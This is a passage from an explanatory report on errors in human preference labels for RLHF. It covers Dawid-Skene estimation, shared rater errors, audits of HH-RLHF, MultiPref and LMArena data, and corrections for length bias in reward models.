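Here y₁ is the first rater's label, and C₁(k, y₁) is the probability that this rater gives it when the truth is k. If the true labels were known instead, counting would give the matrices. Since neither is known, the method starts from a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote, and uses it to estimate the matrices. It then uses the matrices to revise the labels, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

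Suppose labels A and B are equally common, and one rater's accuracy is currently estimated at 90% and two others' at 60%. The first rater says A and the other two say B. The first label multiplies the odds of A by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The other two each divide the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, or by 2.25 together. The odds of A are therefore 9/2.25 = 4, which is a probability of 80%, although a majority vote would choose B.

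The next step revises the matrices. The item counts as 0.8 of an item whose true label is A and 0.2 of an item whose true label is B, so the first rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer and the other two get credit for 0.2 each. Adding up this credit over all the items gives each rater a new accuracy for each class. Each round leaves the observed labels at least as probable under the model as before, but the process can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

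It may seem surprising that agreement alone can reveal accuracy. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, show how this works for three raters and yes-or-no questions. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and they err independently, they agree with probability

q₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

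Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown error rates. The solution for the first rater is

p₁ = ½ − ½ √[(2q₁₂ − 1)(2q₁₃ − 1) / (2q₂₃ − 1)].

In the example, the accurate rater would agree with each of the other two on 58% of items, and those two would agree with each other on 52%. The formula turns these figures back into error rates of 10%, 40% and 40%. It requires that each rater be right more often than wrong. Otherwise a crowd that is usually right would look the same as one that is usually wrong, because reversing every true label leaves the agreement rates unchanged.

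### Simpler and more detailed versions

A full confusion matrix for L possible labels has L(L − 1) free parameters per rater, or 20 for five labels. Li and Yu (2014) warn in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* that the full model often overfits small datasets. The simplest alternative, often called the one-coin model, gives each rater one accuracy, w, for all classes and spreads the mistakes evenly over the wrong labels.

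With two equally common labels, the one-coin model amounts to a weighted vote in which a rater with accuracy w has a weight of log(w/(1 − w)). A 90% accurate rater has a weight of 2.2 and a 60% accurate rater 0.41, so it takes six 60% accurate raters to outvote one 90% accurate rater. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero. The weights depend on estimated accuracies, which are unreliable for raters who have labelled few items. As Joglekar and colleagues point out, a rater who gets one of three answers wrong may have been unlucky, but one who gets ten of thirty wrong probably has a high error rate.

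Neither version allows some items to be harder than others. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, add this by extending the formula for ability and difficulty that Kordi and colleagues used:

P(correct) = λ + (1 − λ) σ(δ(α − β)).

α is the rater's ability and β is the item's difficulty. The model adds δ, how sharply the item separates able raters from weaker ones, and λ, the chance of guessing correctly. Each rater has one ability for positive items and another for negative ones. Setting λ and β to 0 and δ to 1 gives the Dawid-Skene model.

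They tested the versions on two sets of judgments. Five dentists had examined about 4,000 X-rays for tooth decay, and nearly 200 crowd workers had judged whether one sentence implied another. For both groups, the Dawid-Skene model predicted more divided votes than there were. If every item were equally hard, mistakes would be spread across all of them, but real mistakes are concentrated on certain items, and the votes on many others are unanimous. The version with difficulty and δ but no guessing predicted the labels best, though no version fitted the crowd workers' labels closely.

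*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) also adds item difficulty to the model, and trains classifiers on the results. It reports that models with item difficulty outperformed the best existing crowd method in simulations that satisfied the models' assumptions.

Another extension, EBCC, allows for correlated errors directly. *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (2020) explains that EBCC divides each true class into hidden subtypes and models the correlations between raters within them. For example, deer that resemble horses might form one subtype of deer, on which several raters tend to make the same mistake.

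These additions help when raters are divided, but not when an item misleads everyone. When all the raters give an item the same wrong label, they agree just as they would on an easy item. A model built on the assumption that raters are generally competent will therefore classify the misleading item as easy.

### A use in RLHF

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the Dawid-Skene model to preference comparisons. They treated each judgment as a vote for one answer, the other or a tie, and estimated a three-by-three confusion matrix for each rater. They discarded comparisons that the model classified as ties and trained language models on the rest. Comparisons on which reliable raters agreed counted for more in training, but those that divided raters evenly still counted at least half as much as unanimous ones.

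The main dataset, MultiPref, had 10,461 comparisons and 227 raters. A rater's reliability score was the average of their accuracy on the three kinds of true label, so someone who guessed would score about 0.33. The average score was 0.65. Most of the raters who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few comparisons, so their scores are poor estimates of their ability.

The researchers trained two language models, based on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with three variants of direct preference optimization, and compared the results with those from the same training on unweighted votes. On AlpacaEval 2, after the length correction described earlier, all six win rates rose, by between 0.9 and 7.0 percentage points. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult requests, four rose and two fell slightly. For Llama 3 with the standard variant, the win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 43.7% to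 46.6% on Arena-Hard.

Most of the gain came from the new labels. Llama 3's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 37.5% with the new labels and no weighting, and 35.8% with ordinary votes and the weighting. The estimation also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, so some of the benefit may have come from discarding contested comparisons. To test this, Huang and colleagues instead removed the comparisons raters said they were least confident about. This produced about half the gain on Arena-Hard but only a fifth on AlpacaEval 2.

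A second dataset, HelpSteer2, did not record who gave each label. The researchers used a label's position in the list as a substitute for the rater's identity, so those reliability scores are hard to interpret. When trained on this dataset's ordinary votes with one of the three methods, Llama 3 won only 6.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard. The new labels raised this to 26.1%, still below the 36.9% it won before any of this training.

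These results show that the method can improve training, but not that its labels were more often right, since there were no known answers to check them against. The method also assumes that each comparison has one true preference, so it gives a low reliability score to a rater with consistent but unusual taste, just as it does to a careless one.

### When three raters make the same mistake

Suppose five raters compare pairs of answers. Three always choose the longer answer, which is better 60% of the time. The other two read carefully, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. The answers appear as A and B in random order, so one can't tell from the labels that three of the raters are going by length.

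Majority vote always follows the three raters who choose the longer answer, so it is right on only 60% of pairs. The Dawid-Skene method starts from this vote and rates those three raters 100% accurate because they never disagree with it. The careful raters agree with the vote only when they choose the longer answer, either correctly because it is better or mistakenly when it is worse. This happens on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of pairs, so the method rates them 58% accurate. The labels it then produces match the majority vote, so it stops. A developer who used these scores to decide which raters to keep would drop the two careful ones.

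The observed labels are more probable under the wrong solution than under the true accuracies, so a poor starting point is not the only cause of the error. Under conditional independence, three raters who are each 60% accurate would be very unlikely to agree on every pair, while three perfect raters would always agree. The formula from Joglekar and colleagues fails in the same way. When applied to two of the length-driven raters and one careful rater, it gives error rates of 0% for both length-driven raters and 42% for the careful one.

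If the careful raters were independent and only 58% accurate, they would agree with each other on 51% of pairs, but they actually agree on 82%. A statistician who checked the model's predictions against the labels would notice this discrepancy and might suspect that the other three raters had something in common.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) offers a way to use such a suspicion. It requires at least three groups of labels that are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed, but allows any amount of dependence inside each group. In the example, the three length-driven raters can form one group, and each careful rater can form another. The estimates then come out right:

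| Raters | True accuracy | Estimate with five separate raters | Estimate with the three treated as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer answer | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Read carefully | 90% | 58% | 90% |

The combined labels would then be right on about 92% of pairs. But someone has to decide which raters to group together, and perfect agreement is not sufficient evidence, because three excellent raters would also agree. The paper warns that high accuracy does not guarantee independence, and advises keeping human raters from seeing the other labels.

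### How many independent raters a crowd is worth

A formula from survey sampling gives a rough measure of how much shared errors reduce the value of extra raters. Let ρ be the correlation between two raters' errors, where an error counts as 1 and a correct label as 0. Averaging n raters with this correlation reduces chance variation only as much as averaging a smaller number of independent ones:

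effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten raters with a correlation of 0.3 count as 10/3.7 = 2.7 independent raters. A hundred count as 3.26, and no crowd with this correlation can count as more than 1/0.3 = 3.33.

*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) defines the correlation ρ by which items each rater labelled correctly, so researchers need known answers to measure it and can't calculate it from agreement between raters alone.

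The error rates for CIFAR-10N, the relabelled photographs described earlier, give a rough estimate of the correlation between human raters' errors. Individual labels were wrong about 18% of the time. If three raters had erred independently, about 45% of the images would have received at least one wrong label, but only 40% did, because the errors tended to fall on the same images. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, at which ten raters would provide as much information as 3.6 to 5.3 independent ones.

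Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reports similar figures for people who judged how one statement related to another. Ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, depending on the dataset. However, Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people from the same crowd as correct, even when most of them were wrong, so the real correlation between people's errors could be higher. Kohli also drew labels at random from the crowd without tracking who gave them, so the estimate could not capture habits that particular raters shared.

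AI judges did worse by this standard. Kohli tested nine models from seven companies, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. Models from different companies shared almost as many errors as models from the same company. The Dawid-Skene method's labels were right 70.7% of the time on the main dataset, slightly less often than the majority vote, but on another dataset the method raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%.

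Other studies measure shared errors with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two raters are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two raters are each right 80% of the time, chance alone would make them both right or both wrong on 68% of items. If the observed rate is 84%, kappa is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. When two raters have the same error rate, kappa equals the correlation ρ.

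*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) reports kappas of up to 0.40 between crowd workers on a task about how an image network responds to pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and image-recognition models. A mixed group of people and models may therefore share fewer errors than a group of only people or only models. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) notes that kappa can be low simply because one of the two being compared is much more accurate than the other, and high because both favour the same answers.

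The effective number is a warning sign rather than a prediction of how accurate a vote will be. In the example of the five raters, the average correlation between their errors is 0.3, so the formula counts them as 2.3 raters, although one shared habit decides every vote. The formula can also be too pessimistic. Consider two crowds whose raters are wrong 20% of the time overall:

- In the first, half the items are easy, with an error rate of 5%, and half are hard, with an error rate of 35%.
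- In the second, 90% of raters are wrong on a misleading 4.5% of items, and about 17% are wrong on each of the others.

The correlation between raters' errors is about 0.14 in both crowds, so the formula limits each to about seven effective raters. Yet with enough raters, the first crowd's vote would be right on every item, because the error rate never reaches one half. The second crowd's vote would be wrong on 4.5% of items however many people took part.

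### Why raters make the same mistakes

Item difficulty makes raters err on the same items even if the raters have nothing else in common. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much difficulty matters, using the dataset in which four raters explained their labels and later reviewed the explanations. The odds of a wrong label, measured against the consensus, were about 2.1 times the usual odds for an item one standard deviation harder than average, and about 1.35 times for a rater one standard deviation less reliable than average.

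Ambiguity mattered most. The odds of a wrong label were nine times higher on ambiguous items, which corresponds to an increase in a typical rater's error rate from about 6% to 35%. Sentence length and shared vocabulary made almost no difference once the researchers accounted for ambiguity. But they identified ambiguous items partly from the raters' own labels, so some of the association between ambiguity and error came from the way they measured ambiguity.

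When Chew and colleagues counted a label as wrong only if the rater later rejected their own explanation, differences between items almost disappeared and differences between raters became large. Perhaps a difficult item leads people to a conclusion that others reject but that they themselves still find convincing a month or more later. With only four raters, though, the estimate of how much raters differ is very uncertain.

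Instructions can also produce shared errors, because every rater reads the same ones. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the examples shown to crowd workers who helped create 14 datasets. On average, 72.7% of the examples shown for a dataset contained the same short pattern of words, which the researchers consider an underestimate of the bias. Workers could easily notice such a pattern and follow it. Similarly, if every good answer in a rater's instructions is a bulleted list, raters may learn that the developer wants lists. They would then agree in preferring lists, and their agreement would look like evidence of quality.

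Raters with similar backgrounds bring similar assumptions to the task, like the participants in India who took advice to rest as a failure to act. In the study of how image networks respond to pictures, workers agreed more when their reference images were natural photographs than when they were synthetic or blurred. The researchers suggest that people rely on more consistent information when images are familiar. Familiarity could therefore increase agreement whether or not the raters are right.

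Tired raters will also make errors on the same items if they all see the items in the same order, so *Beyond accuracy* (2020) recommends shuffling the order separately for each rater.

Raters may also make the same errors because they use the same AI tool. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked crowd workers to summarise texts, then looked for signs of AI use in their keystrokes and writing. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is unusually easy to give to a chatbot, so the figure may not apply to tasks that only require choosing the better of two answers. But workers who finish those tasks faster also earn more, so they have the same incentive to use one.

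If 40% of raters passed their work to the same chatbot, it would supply at least three of the five votes on 32% of items, enough to decide the majority. The Dawid-Skene method could make this worse, because the raters who used the chatbot would agree with one another and so appear especially reliable. Developers can cause the same problem by showing every rater the same AI suggestions, as Schroeder and colleagues did in their anchoring experiment.

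### What disagreement can't reveal

In the earlier example, the careful raters did not share the others' habit of choosing the longer answer, so their disagreement with the others was evidence of it. If all five had chosen the longer answer every time, they would never have disagreed, and the method would have rated everyone 100% accurate.

Li and Cai prove that no model can detect an error shared by all raters from their labels alone. They write each rater's label as the truth plus an error. Adding an amount to the truth and subtracting it from every rater's error leaves the labels unchanged, so the labels show how far each rater is from the average but not whether the average is correct. For example, suppose three raters score an answer 7, 8 and 9. The true score may be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and +1, or it may be 5, with errors of +2, +3 and +4.

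This can change which supervisor a developer should rely on. Li and Cai construct two situations that differ only in the true answers, with each of two supervisors giving the same labels in both. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. The best way to weight the two supervisors is also reversed. Without known answers, any procedure for deciding whether the student will do better than its supervisor must be wrong at least half the time in one of the situations, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

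Assumptions like conditional independence reduce the information missing for weighting the supervisors but do not eliminate the gap. With at least three supervisors and a suitable version of the assumption, one number remains unknown. More labels from the same supervisors cannot determine it, but items with known answers can. Without such an assumption, the number of unknowns is at most one less than the number of supervisors, however large the student is. The extra error from imperfect weights shrinks in proportion to the number of known answers. The argument about adding and subtracting the same amount holds even without Li and Cai's assumptions of squared loss and linear students.

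In the example of the five raters, 50 pairs with known answers would probably be enough to reverse the conclusion about which raters are more accurate. The length-driven raters would get about 30 right and the careful ones about 45. But this works only if the test includes pairs in which the shorter answer is better. If the developer chose obvious examples in which the better answer was also longer, the three length-driven raters would get a perfect score.

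Choosing test items at random avoids that bias but can miss rare kinds of item. A kind that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100 items. Known answers are also expensive, as Joglekar and colleagues note, because experts have to supply them and developers have to replace them once workers start sharing the answers.

### What averaging leaves in the labels

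With two possible labels and enough raters per item, a majority vote is wrong on exactly the items that most raters get wrong. A flexible classifier trained on enough individual labels is wrong on the same items, because it learns an error only when more than half of raters would make it (the one-half threshold). Voting therefore removes only the mistakes that such a classifier would not have learned anyway. Voting can still help when data are scarce or when a model would otherwise memorise stray mistakes.

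Voting can also make a shared error look more certain. Kohli's AI judges were unanimous on about a third of the items, and 9% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had erred independently. A training method that gives the most weight to agreement, like that of Huang and colleagues, will give full weight to an error that every rater shares.

Voting also does little to reduce the smaller biases that reward models learn. Suppose raters add half a point on the Bradley-Terry scale to the longer of two equally good answers, so each rater chooses the longer one 62% of the time. A majority of nine independent raters chooses it 78% of the time, and a reward model trained on those verdicts learns a bonus of about 1.3 points. Voting also increases a real quality difference of 1 point to about 2.7. Both grow by a factor of roughly two and a half, so the length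 bias is about as strong relative to quality as it was with one rater per pair.

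## What audits of preference data have found

Many reward models train on the same few public collections of comparisons. Shen, Sharma and Qin, in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, noted that nobody had tried to measure and compare these collections, and proposed doing so by their size, label noise and information content. Auditors rarely have a known right answer for each comparison, so every method finds some errors and misses others:

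| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare raters with one another | Carelessness, unclear instructions, differences in taste | Errors that raters share |
| Compare raters with researchers or experts | Shared errors that the experts don't make | Errors that the experts make too |
| Have people re-examine a sample | The likely reason for a doubtful label | Rare kinds of error |
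| Flag labels that a trained model contradicts | Labels that don't fit the pattern of the rest | Errors that do fit the pattern |
| Extract the features that predict choices | Habits common to many raters, including unexpected ones | Isolated slips, and whether a habit is a mistake |

### How often raters agree

The early RLHF projects reported modest agreement. Ouyang and colleagues found that OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, whose labels they did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that researchers and raters agreed only about 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

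Recent figures vary more. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 samples. MultiPref's experts agreed only about 50% of the time, partly because of ties. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that ties make up 26% of the dataset's labels. With ties that common, raters choosing at random would agree only about a third of the time.

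On average, different raters can't agree with one another more often than they would repeat their own choices. Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choices 68% of the time, so a developer could not expect agreement above 68% on similar comparisons. The AI labellers in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but some of that agreement may come from shared errors.

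Comparing raters with experts can reveal some errors that comparing raters with each other misses. *Whose Gold?* examined 2,885 MultiPref comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two pairs gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these comparisons and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, another set of human judgments, the benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners on 8.5% of similar comparisons.

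The experts may have been wrong in some of these cases, so 9.2% is not the crowd workers' error rate. That figure also covers only a quarter of the dataset. Across all of MultiPref, experts and crowd workers picked opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons, depending on how the analyst settles split votes.

### Re-examining a sample

Most audits have used HH-RLHF, the public release of the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a sample of it that people re-examined, and sorts the problems by cause. Some labels seemed to be simple mistakes. In the paper's example, a user calls board games a great idea for a date and asks for "any others". The original rater preferred a reply that offered to invent a board game over one that suggested other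 activities. Even this case is debatable, because "any others" could also mean other board games, though the preferred reply didn't name any.

Yeh and colleagues traced 28% of the disagreements among people re-examining the sample to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion. For example, two people may both find a reply's advice weak but disagree about whether its friendly wording makes up for it. People who re-examine an obvious mistake will usually agree about it, so these percentages leave out most such mistakes and don't show that mistakes are rare.

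In other cases, everyone agreed that both answers were bad, often because both contained harmful suggestions (39%) or misinformation and irrelevant advice (36%). The original raters could not answer "both are bad", so they had to pick one arbitrarily or based on some minor detail. A reward model could learn such a detail if many raters relied on it.

A model can recheck far more labels than people can. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) used GPT-4 to relabel HH-RLHF four times, identified ambiguous comparisons from the results, and produced a cleaned version of the dataset. Repeated labelling shows where GPT-4's labels vary, but not where they are consistently wrong.

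### Labels that a model contradicts

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset and then flipped every label that it contradicted. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a set of comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They then trained a small language model with direct preference optimization on each version of the labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows how often the trained model won.

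| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Flipped where the reward model disagreed | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues concluded that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled, and they treated the flipped labels as correct in the rest of their experiments. With 4,000 test prompts for each dataset, the gain on HH-RLHF is too large to be chance, but the gain on TL;DR could be. Nobody checked whether the labels they flipped had been wrong. After the flips, every label matched the reward model's ranking, so the language model was in effect learning from the reward model. The new labels were more consistent, which could have helped even if many of the original labels reflected unusual tastes rather than mistakes. Claude may also have shared some of the reward model's preferences.

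Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, used a language model to select labels in HH-RLHF for closer inspection. For each comparison, the model estimated the probability of the recorded choice, first without any other examples and then after seeing each of the 15 comparisons with the most similar prompts, along with its label. The researchers flagged the 5% of comparisons where these neighbours had the most unusual effect. They then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro each flagged comparison with its most contradictory neighbour and asked whether either label was reversed. Gemini judged 32.4% of the flagged labels to be wrong, compared with 14.9% of labels chosen at random. In some of the comparisons it faulted, raters had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal.

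Estimates of how many labels are wrong depend heavily on the method. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 48% in a collection of Reddit votes but under 4% in HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. For HH-RLHF, the figures range from 15% to 39%:

| What counts against a label | Share of HH-RLHF labels |
|---|---|
| Gemini faults it, in a random sample (Song and colleagues) | 14.9% |
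| A reward model trained on the labels contradicts it (Xu and colleagues) | 25% |
| Anthropic's researchers choose the other answer (Bai and colleagues) | about 37% |
| Newer language models choose the other answer (Song and colleagues) | about 37% |
| A statistical method flags it as noise (*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*) | 39.0% |

The highest estimate, 39%, can't be a rate of random error. A model that Song and colleagues trained on the original labels agreed with 68.5% of the held-out labels. If that many labels were wrong at random, even a model that always chose the better answer would agree with only 61%. Either the estimate is too high, or many of the errors follow a pattern that models learn.

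### Why a model's objection is weak evidence

A reward model predicts what most raters would choose, so its prediction can differ from the label of a rater who made no mistake. Suppose that on every comparison, 75% of people sincerely prefer one answer and 25% the other. A perfect reward model's predictions will differ from 25% of the labels, and two raters will agree 62.5% of the time. Even though no label in this example is wrong, these figures are close to those that Xu and colleagues and Bai and colleagues reported for HH-RLHF.

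When a model scores the rejected answer higher than the chosen one, a larger gap is stronger evidence that the rater made a mistake. Suppose raters click the wrong button 5% of the time and otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If the gap is 1 point, only about 13% of the labels the model contradicts are misclicks, because raters often sincerely prefer the lower-scoring answer. If the gap is 3 points, about half are misclicks.

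*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a theoretical limit on what any method can recover from one label per comparison. Its proposed method can identify flipped labels only when the gap between the two answers' scores exceeds the order of log n, where n is the number of comparisons. For the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, log n is about 12. If every pair had a gap of 12 points, raters would sincerely choose the lower-scoring answer only about once in the whole dataset. Most pairs have a much smaller gap.

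A model that has learned a bias from the labels will also mark correct labels as wrong when they go against that bias. For example, if Zhao and colleagues had flipped every label in their HH-RLHF sample that differed from their Qwen-based reward model's prediction, the longer answer's share of wins would have risen from 58% to 65%.

A separate model avoids this problem but applies its own standards. Song and colleagues had Gemini, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge 450 flagged comparisons from the HH-RLHF test set. All three gave the same verdict on only 48% of them. Gemini reported 191 errors, but all three models agreed on only 38, mainly because they differed in strictness. Even unanimous verdicts may reflect a preference that people don't share.

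Fixing the training labels that Gemini had marked as wrong raised a new model's accuracy on the original test labels only from 68.5% to 69.0%. Deleting all the flagged comparisons, without using Gemini to check them, raised it to 68.8%. The researchers trained one model from scratch on each version of the training set, so the difference between the two methods may be due to chance.

They also tracked how well a model fitted the faulty labels during training. Although it trained on both faulty and clean labels, it agreed with only 41% of the faulty ones, compared with 71% of the clean ones, so it tended to learn the opposite of what the faulty labels recorded. This supports the idea that those labels conflicted with the rest of the data, but it also means that the model was already filtering out many of the errors. The audit is least likely to find mistakes that raters make consistently, because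 those mistakes match the neighbouring labels.

A reward model's accuracy is also a poor guide to the number of random errors in its data. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped HH-RLHF labels at random before training reward models. Swapping 16% of the labels halved one model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers, and swapping 33% did the same for a larger model. The models' accuracy was much less sensitive to the swaps. Swapping half the labels left nothing to learn about preferences, but scores still rose with answer length (a correlation of 0.39). So a reward model's length bias may not come entirely from its raters.

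### Finding the features that predict choices

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for raters' habits without choosing in advance which ones to test. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other for each pair of answers. The resulting numbers capture how the two answers differ, but people can't interpret them directly.

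To make the differences readable, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs each difference from a few features. It had 32 features and used about four for each pair. Because it uses so few at a time, each feature tends to represent one recognisable difference, such as whether an answer uses emojis. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of it and negative when answer B does.

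GPT-5 then described each feature after reading five pairs with high values. A smaller model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if the model's judgments matched its values better than chance. Finally, they estimated each feature's effect on raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length, and α is a constant. The weight β measures how much the feature matters when length is held fixed, and γ is the weight for length.

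Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The results therefore concern style, content and safety, and provide little evidence about factual mistakes. The table gives examples of features with large effects, in percentage points of predicted win rate. LMArena was formerly called Chatbot Arena.

| Dataset | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
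|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14) |
| PRISM | An informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32) |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | A brief reply without substance (−12) |
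| PKU-SafeRLHF | A long, reflective essay (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | A short, minimal reply (−34) |

Some preferences conflict between datasets. Raters favored flippant jokes in the Reddit and LMArena data but penalized them in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine several datasets, so a reward model may be trained both to favor and to penalize the same feature.

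A model can also learn the wrong lesson from reasonable choices. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points. The researchers read the comparisons and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One user, for instance, wanted help building a website, and the rejected answer recommended a host that used renewable energy. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices might penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

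### How much a few features explain

Movva and colleagues measured how much of raters' behaviour the features capture by predicting choices from the features alone and comparing the results with those of a trained reward model. They used AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On LMArena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 77% for PRISM, about 70% for Community Alignment, 65% for Reddit and 30% for HH-RLHF, and it averaged 67% across the five datasets.

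These features meet several of the conditions for easy learning. They appear in the text of the answers, they are common, and a simple weighted sum is enough to use them. They accounted for almost all of the reward model's ability to predict LMArena voters' choices. The low figure for HH-RLHF suggests that choices there depend more on how an answer relates to its prompt, which the features leave out. Adding information about that relationship to a prediction based on the full embeddings raised AUC for HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

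The percentages do not measure how much error a model learns, because the features include good reasons for a choice. They also do not prove that a feature caused anyone's choice, although a model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal. Raters' own explanations provide some evidence that the features influenced their choices. In Community Alignment, 60% of the written explanations matched at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33% for random features.

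### Votes against refusals on LMArena

LMArena voters' strongest preference was against answers that refused a request. The comparisons where refusal was most pronounced mostly paired an appropriate refusal of a toxic request with an answer that complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the latter. Answers that avoided sexual content also lost 14 points, and this effect remained when the researchers excluded all pairs with an explicit refusal.

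Whether these votes are errors depends on the standard. Visitors write their own prompts, so the people who make harmful requests also judge the replies. A visitor who asks for an explicit story and votes for the model that writes it has accurately reported a preference. But for a developer who wants a safe model, these votes are errors that consistently favor complying with harmful requests.

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the votes and tested it on RewardBench 2. It chose the right answer to 8.9% of the safety questions, when guessing would have scored 25%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The researchers then flipped the labels of the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant change on other subjects. This is better evidence of learning than a correlation, because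 the researchers changed only the labels. The improvement also required flipping few labels, since the two data releases they used contained about 240,000 comparisons before filtering.

Searching for labels that the reward model contradicts would not have solved this problem. If the model has learned to score refusals low, the search would miss the votes against refusals and flag the votes for them. Flipping the flagged labels could therefore make the data less safe.

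The same 1,000 flips also changed the scores of the AI models rated on the site. Of 30 models, 16 gained or lost at least 50 points, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gained 112.

### What public data leave out

All these audits examine public data, including HH-RLHF, which dates from 2022. The leading laboratories don't publish the comparisons they use to train their current models, so outsiders can't check whether the private data contain the same patterns.

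Public datasets also often omit the raters' identities. Without them, researchers can't estimate a confusion matrix for each rater or tell whether a habit is widespread or comes from a few prolific raters. *Whose Gold?* could not use HelpSteer2, which gives only combined scores, or PRISM, where only one person rated each conversation. MultiPref, which has four labels for each comparison, and Community Alignment do identify their raters. Movva and colleagues used the identities in Community Alignment to estimate that 18% of its raters prefer paragraphs to lists, although the average preference for lists is the strongest in that dataset.

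Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that time stamps are often available, but that records of breaks, workload and the material a rater has already seen usually are not. Time stamps without rater identities can show that choices changed in a certain month, but not whether individual raters changed their standards or the company hired new people. One of the tests Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose would check whether raters come to prefer more validating answers as they see more distressing material. Only the companies that hold the raters' records could run it.

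## Correcting for rater errors in training and oversight

A developer who knows that raters favour long answers can correct for this without finding every affected label, either by adjusting the reward model's scores or by telling the language model during training what habits its raters had. Neither method works on errors that nobody has identified. For those, some researchers are designing forms of oversight that still give the right result when a small share of human judgments are wrong.

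### Adjusting scores for length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed penalty from an answer's score for every character. One version subtracts 0.001 points per character, so an extra 1,000 characters lower the score by one point. But reward models differ in how much they favour length, so the same penalty can be too small for one and too large for another.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the correction from each reward model's own scores. They treat a score as the sum of an answer's quality and a bonus that depends only on its length:

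score = quality + bonus(length).

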